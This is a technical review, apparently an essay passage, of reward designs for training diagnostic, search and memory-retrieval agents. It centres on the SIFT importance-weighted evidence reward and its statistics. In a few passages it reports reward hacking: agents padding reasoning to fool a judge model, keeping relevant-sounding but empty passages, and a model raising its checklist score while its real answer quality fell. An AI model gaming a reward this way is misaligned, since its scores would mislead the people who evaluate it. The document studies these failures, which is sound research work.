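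Gates like this have become popular because they let training reward some correct answers more than others. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that answer questions about large images by zooming in on parts of them. Training on outcomes alone raised accuracy on the hardest questions by 28.6%, but lowered a judge model's rating of the searches behind the correct answers by 8.4%. *HaPRL* then multiplied the outcome by a rating of the search, which the judge based partly on a record of how a person had searched the same image. These agents were more accurate than the outcome-trained ones in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Because the rating covers more than the evidence found, the result supports the gate more than it supports any particular way of scoring facts.

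It is less clear how much of the reward should depend on evidence. Evidence accounts for at most 30% of the reward for a correct answer in the search agents of Zhang and colleagues, and for up to two thirds in SIFT. In *StructReward* (2026), which applies a similar gate to reasoning about images, matching the reference steps counts three times as much as the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues got their best results at 30%. At 50%, their agent's accuracy barely changed on BrowseComp but fell from 50.2% to 42.4% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Their evidence measure differs from SIFT's, so this doesn't show that SIFT's share is too high, but Li and colleagues don't test other values of α and β.

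### When do the weights rank two workups correctly?

Li and colleagues support the weights with a short theorem, Proposition 1. Suppose each fact has a true relevance r_f ≥ 0, which nobody observes, and the scorer's weight is proportional to it apart from a bounded error:

w_f = a · r_f + ε_f, with a > 0 and |ε_f| ≤ σ

Let V(D) be the total true relevance of the facts in D. If trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ discovered the sets D₁ and D₂, and

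V(D₁) − V(D₂) > (σ/a) × (|D₁| + |D₂|)

then CR(τ₁) > CR(τ₂). If both diagnoses are also correct and took the same number of steps, τ₁ gets the higher reward.

The proof takes three steps.

1. The difference in total weight between the two sets is a × (V(D₁) − V(D₂)), plus the errors in D₁, minus the errors in D₂.
2. In the worst case, every error in D₁ is −σ and every error in D₂ is +σ. The errors then lower the difference by σ × (|D₁| + |D₂|), which the condition makes too small to cancel it.
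3. Both trajectories come from the same record, so dividing by the record's total weight preserves the order. With equal steps and correct diagnoses, the rewards differ by (α + η) times the difference in criticality recall, which is positive.

The allowance for error grows with the number of facts discovered, which limits what the proposition can guarantee. Rounding to whole numbers alone can put a score off by half a point, so take σ = 0.5 and a = 1. For the Bouveret patient, the endoscopy and the laboratory tests revealed two facts each, so the allowance is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If GPT-5.1's scores are close to the truth, the gap is about 4 and the guarantee holds. For two workups of a typical MIMIC-CDM case that discovered 60 and 40 facts, the allowance is 50. Even if all of the record's 16 or so relevant facts were hallmark findings, their total weight would be only about 48. The proposition therefore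 gives no guarantee for long workups, where over-collection is the main worry.

The bound is looser than it has to be, because a fact that both workups discovered has the same error in both totals, and that error cancels. If the two workups share 35 facts, only the other 25 + 5 = 30 can contribute error, and the allowance falls to 15. Random errors would also tend to offset one another, but systematic errors would not. For example, a scorer that gave every routine laboratory value a 1 instead of a 0 would bring back much of the recall reward's problem. Li and colleagues give no estimate of σ, so the proposition describes what accurate scores would achieve without showing that GPT-5.1's scores are accurate. It also assumes that the matching model identifies the discovered facts without mistakes.

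The assumption that relevance adds up is harder to defend. The CT showed a mass in the duodenum, and the endoscopy showed an 8-centimetre gallstone in the same place. Both findings are of the same object, yet each scores 3. Once the agent has seen the stone, it learns very little from the mass on the CT. Facts can also be worth more together than apart. The guidelines for diagnosing pancreatitis require two of three findings: typical pain, raised enzymes and characteristic imaging. The second finding establishes the diagnosis and the third mostly confirms it, but a sum of fixed weights gives each finding the same credit regardless of order.

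A sum also lets minor items make up for a missing major one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an influential method that scores answers against a weighted checklist, defines an "Essential" item as one whose omission invalidates the response, but under a weighted sum, omitting it only lowers the total. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions from such a sum. Its checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. When the same checklist items were grouped, and a group earned credit only if every item in it was satisfied, the model recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria.

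SIFT is less exposed to this problem. Its agent can't earn points by writing more, because the facts have to come from test results, and it loses all or nearly all of the credit for evidence if it misses the diagnosis. But when a workup reaches the correct diagnosis, several supporting findings can make up for a missing hallmark.

### Fixed categories instead of case-by-case scores

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ClinVerse*, built a simulated clinic from 150,000 hospital cases, in which an agent interviews a patient and orders tests. The agent's interview score is also a weighted share. Each piece of information the patient could report has a weight of 3 if it is key, 2 if it is supporting and 1 if it is background. The score is the total weight of what the agent drew out divided by the total weight of everything the opening complaint hadn't revealed. Chen and colleagues chose these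 weights to keep many low-value details from dominating the score.

The lowest weight in the ClinVerse scheme is 1, so even background details add to the reward, and enough of them can dominate it. If the 115 irrelevant facts in an average MIMIC-CDM record each had a weight of 1, they would make up at least 70% of the total weight, even if all 16 remaining facts scored 3. SIFT avoids this mainly because its scale includes 0. The ClinVerse scheme may work well enough for interviews, which probably contain fewer trivial facts than a laboratory database.

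For tests, ClinVerse counts each finding equally, scoring the agent by the share of the record's hidden test findings it retrieved, and reports the share of abnormal findings separately. Abnormality is an easy substitute for importance because it requires neither a scorer nor knowledge of the diagnosis. But it would give full credit for the Bouveret patient's lipase, which was abnormal but misleading.

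When Chen and colleagues used the ClinVerse score to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO, the share of abnormal findings it retrieved rose from 48.4% to 57.6%, and its accuracy on specific diagnoses rose from 7.8% to 16.6%. But its weighted interview score fell from 14.3% to 6.7%, apparently because it learned to rely on tests and ask the patient less. Weighting the interview by importance was therefore not enough to make it interview well. These changes are measured from the original model, before both supervised training and GRPO, so the interview score may have started to fall during supervised training.

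## What happened when the two rewards were compared directly?

Li and colleagues compared the two rewards on 81 rare-disease cases held back for testing. They used four versions of Qwen3-32B: the untrained model, one trained on the recall reward, and two trained on the SIFT reward, with η (the credit for evidence after a wrong diagnosis) set to 0 and 0.2. The recall-trained agent covered more of the records but collected more low-value evidence. The SIFT-trained agents found more of the informative facts with less noise, and their evidence led to more correct diagnoses.

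### One diagnostician for four agents

In this comparison, each of the four agents ordered tests, and GPT-5.1 then read the trajectory and made the diagnosis that was scored. An agent's accuracy normally depends on which tests it orders and how well it interprets the results, and training can change either. If the recall-trained agent had made its own diagnoses, a poor score could have meant that it ordered the wrong tests or that its training had given it little practice in naming diseases. With GPT-5.1 diagnosing every case, differences in accuracy should come from the evidence the agents gathered, or from chance. Even with the whole record in its prompt, GPT-5.1 diagnosed only 54% of the rare cases correctly, which limited the gains possible from better evidence.

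The separation isn't complete. GPT-5.1 both scored the facts for SIFT and made the diagnoses, so the SIFT reward trained agents to find what GPT-5.1 rates as decisive. Another diagnostician might rely on different findings and benefit less. Li and colleagues also define a trajectory as ending with the agent's own diagnosis, and they don't say whether they removed that diagnosis before GPT-5.1 read the rest. If they left it in, a good guess by the agent could have helped GPT-5.1.

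They measured the evidence in three ways:

- Information coverage is the share of the record's facts that the agent discovered, which is the same quantity as the recall reward.
- The noise ratio is the share of the discovered facts that have weight 0.
- The critical information ratio is the share of the discovered facts that have weight 3.

The recall-trained agent's high coverage shows little more than that its training worked, because its reward was based on coverage. The extra noise it collected is more informative, because there were few irrelevant facts to find. The rare-disease records contain only 9.7 facts on average, and about three of those have weight 0. The difference should be larger in the MIMIC-CDM records, which hold far more irrelevant facts, but Li and colleagues ran this comparison only on rare diseases. They chose rare diseases because these have no obvious default workup,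 so the choice of tests matters more.

The noise ratio probably understates needless testing too. It counts only facts on the record's list, so it misses any results the simulator makes up for tests the patient never had.

A more serious problem is that the recall-trained agent may differ from the SIFT-trained agents in more than the weights. Li and colleagues describe its reward only as the fraction of all facts discovered and don't mention an accuracy term, while the SIFT reward depends heavily on a correct diagnosis. If the recall reward had no accuracy term, the one in the SIFT reward could account for part of the SIFT agents' advantage. A closer control would be the full SIFT reward with every fact's weight set to 1.

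The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Li and colleagues plot the accuracies but report no test of the difference between the recall-trained agent and the SIFT-trained ones. With 81 cases, a difference has to be large to stand out from chance, because only the cases that one agent gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If there were 20 such cases, one agent would have to get at least 15 of them right for an exact test to give p below 0.05. That is a lead of 10 cases, or 12 percentage points.

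### Two patients

One of the rare-disease patients was a 42-year-old woman with pain in the upper right of her abdomen, vomiting and normal laboratory results. The first images suggested a widened bile duct. Later ones showed that the portal vein, which carries blood from the gut to the liver, was wide, and a Doppler ultrasound confirmed an aneurysm there. These aneurysms are rare, making up less than 3% of all visceral aneurysms (those in the vessels of the abdominal organs), according to *Asymptomatic saccular portal vein aneurysm* (Villani, Lupo and colleagues, 2022). Ordinary ultrasound shows the widening, and Doppler can show venous blood flowing through it, as *A new classification of congenital abnormalities of UPVS* describes. That flow distinguishes an aneurysm from a cyst or a bile-filled duct.

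GPT-5.1, here acting as an agent that chose its own tests, mistook the widened vein for a biliary cyst and never ordered the Doppler. The untrained Qwen3-32B diagnosed blocked blood flow out of the liver, although the liver tests were normal. The SIFT-trained agents followed up the widened vein with a Doppler and got the diagnosis right. A Doppler scan of one vein probably returns only one or two facts, so it would add little to the recall reward but a lot to the SIFT reward if one of them is a hallmark finding.

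Li and colleagues don't describe how the recall-trained agent handled this patient, but they do describe how it handled a six-week-old infant with a swollen abdomen, an unusually small head and poor growth. Imaging showed a widened bowel and a narrow anus. The SIFT-trained agents ordered a contrast enema and a colonoscopy, which revealed the correct diagnosis, pouches in the wall of the lower rectum. GPT-5.1 pursued a genetic cause with a biopsy and gene sequencing, while the recall-trained agent concentrated on functional problems such as reflux. Both reached a wrong diagnosis. The researchers picked both patients because the agents differed on them, so we can't infer from these cases how often such differences occur.

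### Does decisive evidence predict a correct diagnosis?

Four agents and 81 cases give 324 workups. Li and colleagues used them to fit a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a correct diagnosis varies with the three measures of evidence:

log(p / (1 − p)) = c_agent + 9.155 × critical information ratio − 1.706 × noise ratio + 1.479 × coverage

Here p is the probability that the diagnosis is correct. Each of the four agents has its own constant, c_agent, so the coefficients mostly reflect differences between workups by the same agent. The analysis also accounts for each case appearing four times.

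The coefficients are in log-odds, so a rise of 0.1 in the critical information ratio multiplies the odds of a correct diagnosis by e^0.9155, or about 2.5. The last two columns of the table show the same conversion for all three measures, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value | A rise of 0.1 multiplies the odds by | 95% interval |
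|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information ratio | 9.155 | 2.077 | < 0.001 | 2.50 | 1.66 to 3.75 |
| Noise ratio | −1.706 | 1.058 | 0.107 | 0.84 | 0.69 to 1.04 |
| Coverage | 1.479 | 0.838 | 0.077 | 1.16 | 0.98 to 1.37 |

If the chance of a correct diagnosis is 40%, multiplying the odds by 2.5 raises it to 62%. For an agent that has discovered ten facts, a rise of 0.1 means one more of the ten is a hallmark finding.

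Li and colleagues conclude that success depends primarily on finding decisive information, not on collecting more evidence overall. Only the critical information ratio is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the other two measures have no effect. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never evidence for it. To argue that an effect is negligible, researchers have to say how large an effect would matter and then show that the data rule it out. These data don't rule out an important effect of coverage. If coverage rose from 0.4 to 0.9 while the other two measures stayed the same, the best estimate is that the odds of success would double, with a 95% interval from a slight fall to almost a fivefold rise.

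Another common mistake is to infer that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, advise testing the difference directly. Li and colleagues don't do this, but their figures allow a rough test. The coefficients of the critical information ratio and coverage differ by 7.68. The standard error of that difference can't be larger than the sum of the two standard errors, 2.92, so the difference is at least 2.6 standard errors and p is below 0.01. The critical information ratio therefore predicts success more strongly per point than coverage does. But an agent can probably change its coverage by much more than its critical information ratio, so coverage's weaker effect per point could add up.

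The regression holds the critical information ratio constant, so the coefficient of the noise ratio measures the predicted change when irrelevant facts replace facts with weight 1 or 2. When irrelevant facts replace hallmark findings, both ratios change. If this happens to a tenth of the discovered facts, the predicted odds fall by about two thirds (e^−1.086 = 0.34). The regression is therefore compatible with the view that noise does harm, mainly by crowding out decisive evidence.

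### The regression and the reward measure different things

The critical information ratio is a share of what the agent found, whereas criticality recall, which SIFT rewards, is a share of what there was to find. The two measures can differ widely, as they do for the Bouveret patient's record.

| Tests ordered | Facts found | Hallmark findings | Critical information ratio | Criticality recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
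| Endoscopy | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Endoscopy and CT | 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Endoscopy, CT and laboratory tests | 11 | 3 | 0.27 | 1 |

Adding the CT to the endoscopy reveals two more hallmark findings, including the fistula, and raises criticality recall from 0.25 to 1. But it lowers the critical information ratio, because the CT also returns five facts with lower weights. If the regression described cause and effect, ordering the CT would cut this patient's odds of a correct diagnosis by 57%, which is hard to believe. The laboratory tests would then cut the remaining odds by 44%. Under the SIFT reward, the laboratory tests incur only the small step penalty.

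An agent trained to maximise the critical information ratio would do best to stop after its first hallmark finding, so the regression supports SIFT indirectly at most. It suggests that decisive facts matter, and the comparison of the four agents suggests that training on criticality recall produces a better mix of facts, but neither result shows that criticality recall itself predicts success.

Differences between cases may explain part of the association. Some diseases have an unmistakable sign that appears on several tests, which makes them easier to diagnose and tends to give any agent that works them up a high critical information ratio. The agents' constants don't remove this problem, because it comes from differences between patients. The allowance for repeated cases may not remove it either, since the usual adjustment corrects the standard errors but doesn't account for differences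 in difficulty. Makin and Orban de Xivry advise against causal language unless the researchers manipulated the variable. Li and colleagues manipulated the reward, not the critical information ratio, so the causal evidence has to come from the four agents' accuracies.

GPT-5.1 had the diagnosis when it scored the facts, and it had to reserve a 3 for findings that nearly settled that diagnosis. In the comparison, it had to name the diagnosis from the facts the agents had found. A strong association was therefore likely from the start, since the regression partly tests whether GPT-5.1 reaches a diagnosis after seeing facts it had already rated as nearly sufficient. The check is still useful because mostly arbitrary scores would have failed it, but it would have been much stronger if physicians or an unrelated model had scored the facts.

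### How much did accuracy improve?

For their main results, Li and colleagues let each agent make its own diagnoses. They also trained a second, larger open-weight model, Kimi-K2.5, and tested several closed models. The figures below are the shares of cases diagnosed correctly.

| Model | Rare diseases (81 cases) | MIMIC-CDM (75 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.349 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-32B, SIFT | 0.395 | 0.541 |
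| Kimi-K2.5, untrained | 0.378 | 0.568 |
| Kimi-K2.5, SIFT | 0.424 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5 | 0.419 | 0.567 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.407 | 0.577 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.319 | 0.519 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.357 | 0.595 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.386 | 0.573 |

SIFT training raised accuracy by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, which means the models got three to five more patients right per test set. The trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-32B and Kimi-K2.5 had the same prompts, simulator and turn limit, so the before-and-after comparisons are fair.

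The published scores come with margins of between ±0.013 and ±0.047, but Li and colleagues don't define them. Many of the scores don't correspond to a whole number of patients (0.349 × 81 is 28.3), so they are presumably averages over repeated runs, and the margins may describe the spread between runs. In that case they leave out the luck of which patients ended up in the test set. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion is

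√(p(1 − p) / N)

For the untrained Qwen3-32B on rare diseases, this formula gives 0.053, about three times the published margin of 0.018. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows in simulations that even this formula tends to produce error bars that are too narrow on small test sets. The alternatives it recommends include the Wilson interval. For 34 correct diagnoses out of 81, roughly the score of the SIFT-trained Kimi-K2.5, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 32% to 53%.

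A before-and-after comparison can be more precise than this, because both versions of the model face the same patients and the precision depends on how often their results differ. But four extra patients are so few that even if SIFT training had gained four correct diagnoses and lost none, an exact test would give p = 0.125. Averaging over several runs would help somewhat. The better evidence is that all four gains are positive and similar in size, although the two models were tested on the same patients, so their results aren't fully independent. Training probably improved accuracy, but the amount is uncertain.

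Repeating the training could also change the result. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs with nearly the same settings produced models whose average scores were within about 2 points of each other, but repeated evaluations on a 50-task benchmark differed by about 11 points. If SIFT training is similarly stable, the small test sets create more uncertainty than variation between training runs.

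Li and colleagues emphasise that the SIFT-trained Kimi-K2.5 surpassed every frontier model they tested. Its lead over GPT-5 on rare diseases was 0.005, equivalent to less than half a patient, and its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MIMIC-CDM was 0.018, or between one and two patients. Leads this small can easily reverse on a larger test. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs that went wrong, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it was expanded from 36 samples to 500.

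The prompts also differed. The frontier models' prompt emphasized diagnosing as quickly as possible and told them the reward would depend on speed, while the rare-disease agents' prompt advised them to prefer decisive tests. The frontier models in the table date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

The accuracy table also can't show that the importance weights caused the improvement. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend a control that differs from the experimental condition only in the feature under study, but an untrained model lacks everything training provides, including practice at naming diseases, using the required format and finishing within seven turns. A reward for correct diagnoses alone might have taught much of this, but Li and colleagues report no agent trained on one. The recall-trained agent isn't in the accuracy table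 either.

*MLToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning development, includes a control of this kind. Its researchers trained a model three times with their own method, SPICE, and three times on outcomes alone. All six runs used the same starting checkpoint, tasks and number of updates. On tasks like those in training, the average success rate was 68.7% with SPICE and 47.9% with outcomes alone. On less familiar tasks, SPICE led by only 5 points, but every SPICE run beat every outcome-only run. For SIFT, the equivalent experiment would train one group of agents on accuracy alone, another on the SIFT reward with equal weights and a third on the full SIFT reward. Comparing the first two groups would show how much rewarding evidence helps, and comparing the last two would show how much the weights help.

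## When is counting facts a good reward?

A recall reward credits marginal facts only if the list includes them. Suppose a question takes four facts to answer, and the list contains only those four. An agent can't raise its score with trivia, and each fact it finds brings it closer to the answer. If each fact leads to the next, they are also about equally important, because any missing link breaks the chain. Weighting them by importance would then add little.

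Counting has practical advantages too. With four facts on the list, a failed trajectory can score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 instead of always scoring 0, so groups of failed trajectories tie less often. If the facts are names, a program can find them with a text search, whereas SIFT needs a language model to read every trajectory. The score also doesn't depend on how any model rates the importance of each fact.

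Web search comes closest to this ideal, because researchers often build training questions backwards from the answer. They might start with "Who directed *Titanic*?", replace the title with "the 1997 film starring Leonardo DiCaprio", and then replace the actor's name with "the actor who won an Academy Award for *The Revenant*". The agent has to recover the names they removed, so listing those names takes no extra work.

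### Partial credit for near misses

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, used these leftover names to give failed trajectories partial credit. Their method is E-GRPO, which *Chaining the Evidence* later included as a comparison. Its reward is

- 1 if the answer is correct,
- α × γ / γ_max if the answer is wrong,
- 0 if the trajectory breaks the required format or runs too long.

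Here γ is the share of the listed names that appear word for word in the agent's reasoning, γ_max is the highest share in the group, and α is 0.3. An agent that identifies the actor but not the film, and then names the wrong director, earns 0.15 if another trajectory in the group found both names.

Before training anything, Zhao and colleagues checked whether finding the names correlated with answering correctly. They ran a search agent eight times on each question in a sample. On 1,939 questions, the correct runs had found a larger share of the names than the failed runs, and on 487 the reverse was true. Because this compares runs on the same question, it can't be explained by some questions being easier than others. But it doesn't show whether the agent found the names before the answer, since an agent that already has the answer can easily look up the remaining names. In one published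 example, the agent had to identify the explorer Karl Weyprecht from a ship, a scientific initiative and a medal. It had already settled on Weyprecht when it first named the initiative, the International Polar Year.

The training experiments are better evidence. The table gives the percentage of questions that agents answered correctly on four difficult search benchmarks.

| Model | Reward | GAIA | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch |
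|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Outcome only | 33.0 | 6.3 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | E-GRPO | 36.9 | 9.3 | 18.1 | 42.0 |
| 30 billion parameters | Outcome only | 47.6 | 12.3 | 25.7 | 45.3 |
| 30 billion parameters | E-GRPO | 48.5 | 12.9 | 26.4 | 46.7 |

E-GRPO scores higher in all eight comparisons, but the gains are modest, averaging 2.2 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger one. The GAIA subset has 103 questions, so the larger model's gain there amounts to about one question. E-GRPO's mixed results in *Chaining the Evidence* also suggest that the benefit is small and somewhat unreliable. Still, the larger model made fewer tool calls during training with E-GRPO than without it. Counting didn't lead to over-collection here, presumably because the list contained nothing marginal for the agent to collect.

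In early experiments, a language model judged whether the agent had found each name, and the agent learned to pad its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases that fooled the judge. Replacing the judge with an exact text match prevented this. Zhao and colleagues searched for the names only in the agent's reasoning, not in the pages it retrieved, because failed agents often retrieved a page with the right name and overlooked it.

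However, exact matching can count a guess as a discovery. In a failed attempt at the Weyprecht question, the agent mentioned the correct medal only as an example of an honour it might look for, but it would have been credited with finding it. The agent went on to name Weyprecht's co-leader, Julius von Payer.

### How large should the credit be?

In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried nearly the same idea and got no benefit. They trained a 14-billion-parameter search agent on questions built from Wikipedia and gave each failed trajectory a bonus of λ times the share of the required names it had retrieved.

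| Benchmark | No bonus (λ = 0) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 40.9 | 39.6 | 37.5 |

All six scores with a bonus are lower than the score without one, most of them only slightly. With λ = 0.9, the agent's average reward during training was about 0.2 higher than with no bonus because it was collecting the bonus, but its accuracy was no better.

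The printed formula for this reward contains what must be a slip. It reads

r = max(r_correctness + λ × r_recall, 1)

If a program took the larger of the two values, every trajectory would earn exactly 1, because a wrong answer's bonus is at most 0.9 and a correct answer gets no bonus. Every group would tie, and the agent would learn nothing. The accompanying text describes a cap that reserves the highest score for correct answers, which calls for "min" instead of "max". The training curves also fit "min", since they would have been flat under "max".

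Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the null result. The first is that the bonus goes to the whole trajectory, so the step that found a name gets no special credit. This can't be the full explanation, because E-GRPO has the same limitation and still helped. The second, which is more convincing, is that the training questions were easy enough for the outcome reward to teach most of the necessary skills. The team had kept only questions that the starting model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. With eight attempts per question, all eight fail about 10% of the time at a success rate of 25% and only 0.4% of the time at 50%, so there were few all-wrong groups for the bonus to help with.

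Two other differences from E-GRPO may have contributed. InfoAgent's bonus counts a name if it turns up in the retrieved text, whether or not the agent noticed it, which is the kind of matching that Zhao and colleagues had rejected as too noisy. And the bonuses were larger. To see why that matters, take a group of four trajectories in which one is correct, two are wrong but found every name, and one is wrong and found nothing. GRPO gives them these advantages:

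| Largest possible bonus | Correct | Wrong, found every name | Wrong, found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.3 | +1.63 | −0.27 | −1.09 |
| 0.5 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 0.9 | +0.74 | +0.49 | −1.72 |

With a bonus of 0.3, the update still discourages the near misses, but less than it discourages the complete failure. With a bonus of 0.9, it reinforces them, including their wrong answers. The bonus above which near misses are reinforced depends on the mix of trajectories in the group, and for this group it is 0.5.

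Zhao and colleagues' own tests of α fit this pattern. The smaller model's scores on all four benchmarks rose as α went from 0 to 0.1 to 0.3, then fell at 0.5. On BrowseComp-ZH, it scored 15.1 at 0.5, below its 17.5 with no partial credit. So even when the list contains only what the answer needs, the count seems to work best for ranking failures, with the partial credit small enough that a failure still gets much less reward than a success.

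### When the goal is a complete list

Some questions have many correct answers, such as which launch sites sent a rocket into orbit in 2021. The user wants all of them, so the share of correct answers found measures the goal directly, except that it doesn't account for wrong answers on the list.

Even so, Shi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SPADER*, argue that equal credit is a poor way to train for it. An agent can pick up the Kennedy Space Center and other famous sites in its first search or two, and it then has little incentive to keep looking for obscure ones. Their reward therefore depends on how many trajectories in the group found the same answer:

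reward for a newly found answer = α + β / N

N is the number of trajectories that found a given answer, and the main experiments use α = 1 and β = 4. In a group of eight, the reward is 1.5 for an answer that all eight found and 5 for an answer that only one found. Each search carries a fixed penalty, and the agent's final list receives a separate F1 score, which is lowered by both omissions and wrong answers.

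The table shows Qwen3-8B's F1 scores on four question sets for different values of β. The "Untrained" column gives the scores of the same model without training, prompted to alternate between reasoning and searching.

| Question set | Untrained | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | 0.218 | 0.239 | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.336 |
| Mintaka | 0.404 | 0.373 | 0.594 | 0.611 | 0.602 |
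| WebQSP | 0.318 | 0.256 | 0.371 | 0.388 | 0.381 |
| QUEST | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.127 | 0.123 |

When β is 0, the search reward counts all correct answers equally. On three of the four sets, training on this reward left the model worse than it was before training, even though the count is very close to the task's goal. Adding a small bonus for rarity recovered most of the lost performance.

Rarity may not explain all of the improvement, though. Changing β also changes the size of the reward for a discovery relative to the search penalty and the final F1 score. An answer that only one trajectory found earns 1 when β is 0 and 5 when β is 4. Shi and colleagues kept α at 1 throughout, so a larger reward given equally to every discovery might have produced some of the same improvement.

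Rarity is also different from importance. The obscure launch site is no more useful to the user than the famous one, and the extra reward for finding it only offsets the agent's tendency to neglect it. This is safe because only correct answers earn the extra reward. Applied to a hospital record, the same formula would favor results that only one workup in eight uncovered, and many of those would be rare because there was no reason to order the test in the other seven.

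### Finding the evidence that is still missing

An assistant that has talked to someone for months faces a similar search problem. To answer a question about something the user once mentioned, it has to find a few relevant messages among thousands. The research datasets for this task mark the messages that support each answer, so the designer again has a short list of necessary facts.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA*, trained a small model to write the search queries. They reward each query for the marked messages that earlier queries had missed:

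R = x × [1 + p × (1 − x)]

where x is the share of the still-missing messages that the query finds, and p is the share of all the marked messages that the agent already had. Suppose a question needs four messages. A first query that finds one of them earns 0.25. If the agent already has three, a query that finds the fourth earns 1. Under ordinary recall each message would earn 0.25 whenever it turned up. The term with p gives a little extra for partial progress late in the search, so finding one of the last two messages earns 0.625 instead of 0.5.

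GRPO compares queries written from the same point in the search and rescales their rewards, so the higher reward for the last message doesn't necessarily produce a larger update. The choice of training examples may matter more. Deng and colleagues saved the state of the search before each query and discarded states where the sampled queries all found nothing new or all found everything that was left. The model therefore practised on half-finished searches in which the choice of query made a difference.

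The query writer has only 0.6 billion parameters. Training it raised the whole system's accuracy from 68.4% to 77.4% on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and from 59.8% to 71.3% on the 101 test questions of a second set, LongMemEval-S. The system also did better on both sets with the trained query writer than with an untrained one of 30 billion parameters. On LoCoMo, searches after the first round added 25.0 percentage points to the share of marked messages found, compared with 14.1 before training, so the model learned to look for what was missing.

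These figures support the training procedure as a whole. Deng and colleagues leave for future work a comparison with plain recall or with a reward that also depends on the final answer. The lead over the larger model also depended on how the system stored its evidence, and disappeared when they replaced a graph of verified facts with a simple list.

### Similar text is not the same as a key fact

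A list of key facts helps only if the reward checks for those facts. Jiang, Li and Li (2026) settled on a counting reward in *MemRetriever* after a looser one failed. Their agent searches a store of past conversations, builds a pool of evidence and periodically prunes it. Another model then answers the question from what remains.

Jiang and colleagues first rewarded pruning by how closely the remaining text resembled the reference evidence in wording and meaning. The agent learned to keep passages that sounded relevant but lacked the key facts. These passages accumulated, and the reward kept rising while the answers got no better. The researchers then switched to counting the key facts that the evidence covered. This reduced the clutter but led the agent to sometimes delete a passage that contained a key fact.

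The final pruning reward deducts 0.6 for each key fact lost. If no key fact is lost, it adds 0.1 for each passage removed, up to 0.3. Consider an agent that is thinking of deleting three doubtful passages, where q is the chance that this would lose one key fact. The expected reward is

0.3 × (1 − q) − 0.6 × q

which is positive only if q is below one third. The agent should therefore leave the passages alone unless it is fairly sure they are useless.

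The search steps also have a counting reward. Each step's reward is the increase in the share of key facts covered, minus a small penalty for the queries. Jiang and colleagues added the penalty because they expected the agent to make many unnecessary searches without it. Even with a perfect list of key facts, an agent with no penalty would always have a reason to run another search that might find a missing fact.

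With all these parts in place, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on LoCoMo from 78.5% to 83.0%, while the average number of tokens fell from 754 to 673. Jiang and colleagues give no figures for the rewards they abandoned, so their account of what failed and how they fixed it is not a controlled comparison. The account is plausible, though, and what they describe resembles the padding that Zhao and colleagues saw when a language model judged the matches.

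Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LazyMem*, put the treatment of irrelevant material directly into the reward. Their model reads a stretch of conversation and decides whether to keep or drop each message. Part of its reward is

η × (share of the marked messages kept) + (1 − η) × (share of the other messages dropped)

with η above 0.5, because the answering model can't recover a message that is gone but can usually cope with an extra one. The table applies this formula and two simpler scores to the same four behaviours. It assumes a stretch of 20 messages, two of them marked, and η = 0.7.

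| Behaviour | Recall | Share of all 20 decisions correct | LazyMem formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Keep both marked messages and three others | 1 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Keep one marked message and nothing else | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Drop everything | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Recall gives the careful selection and keeping everything the same score. The share of correct decisions ranks dropping everything above the careful selection, because most messages are irrelevant and dropping them counts as correct. The LazyMem formula ranks the careful selection first, but its ranking of the other strategies depends on η. Keeping everything ranks above keeping a single marked message only if η is above two thirds.

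Because an unmarked message may still be useful background, Yu and colleagues add a second measure later in training. A language model gives each kept message two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how useful it is to the question and one for how faithful its shortened version is to the original. These ratings, averaged over the kept messages, become part of the reward, which then combines a count with a graded score. The finished system answered 85% of LongMemEval questions correctly from an average of 213 tokens of evidence, about a twentieth of what the strongest competing system used.

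### Vital and okay facts

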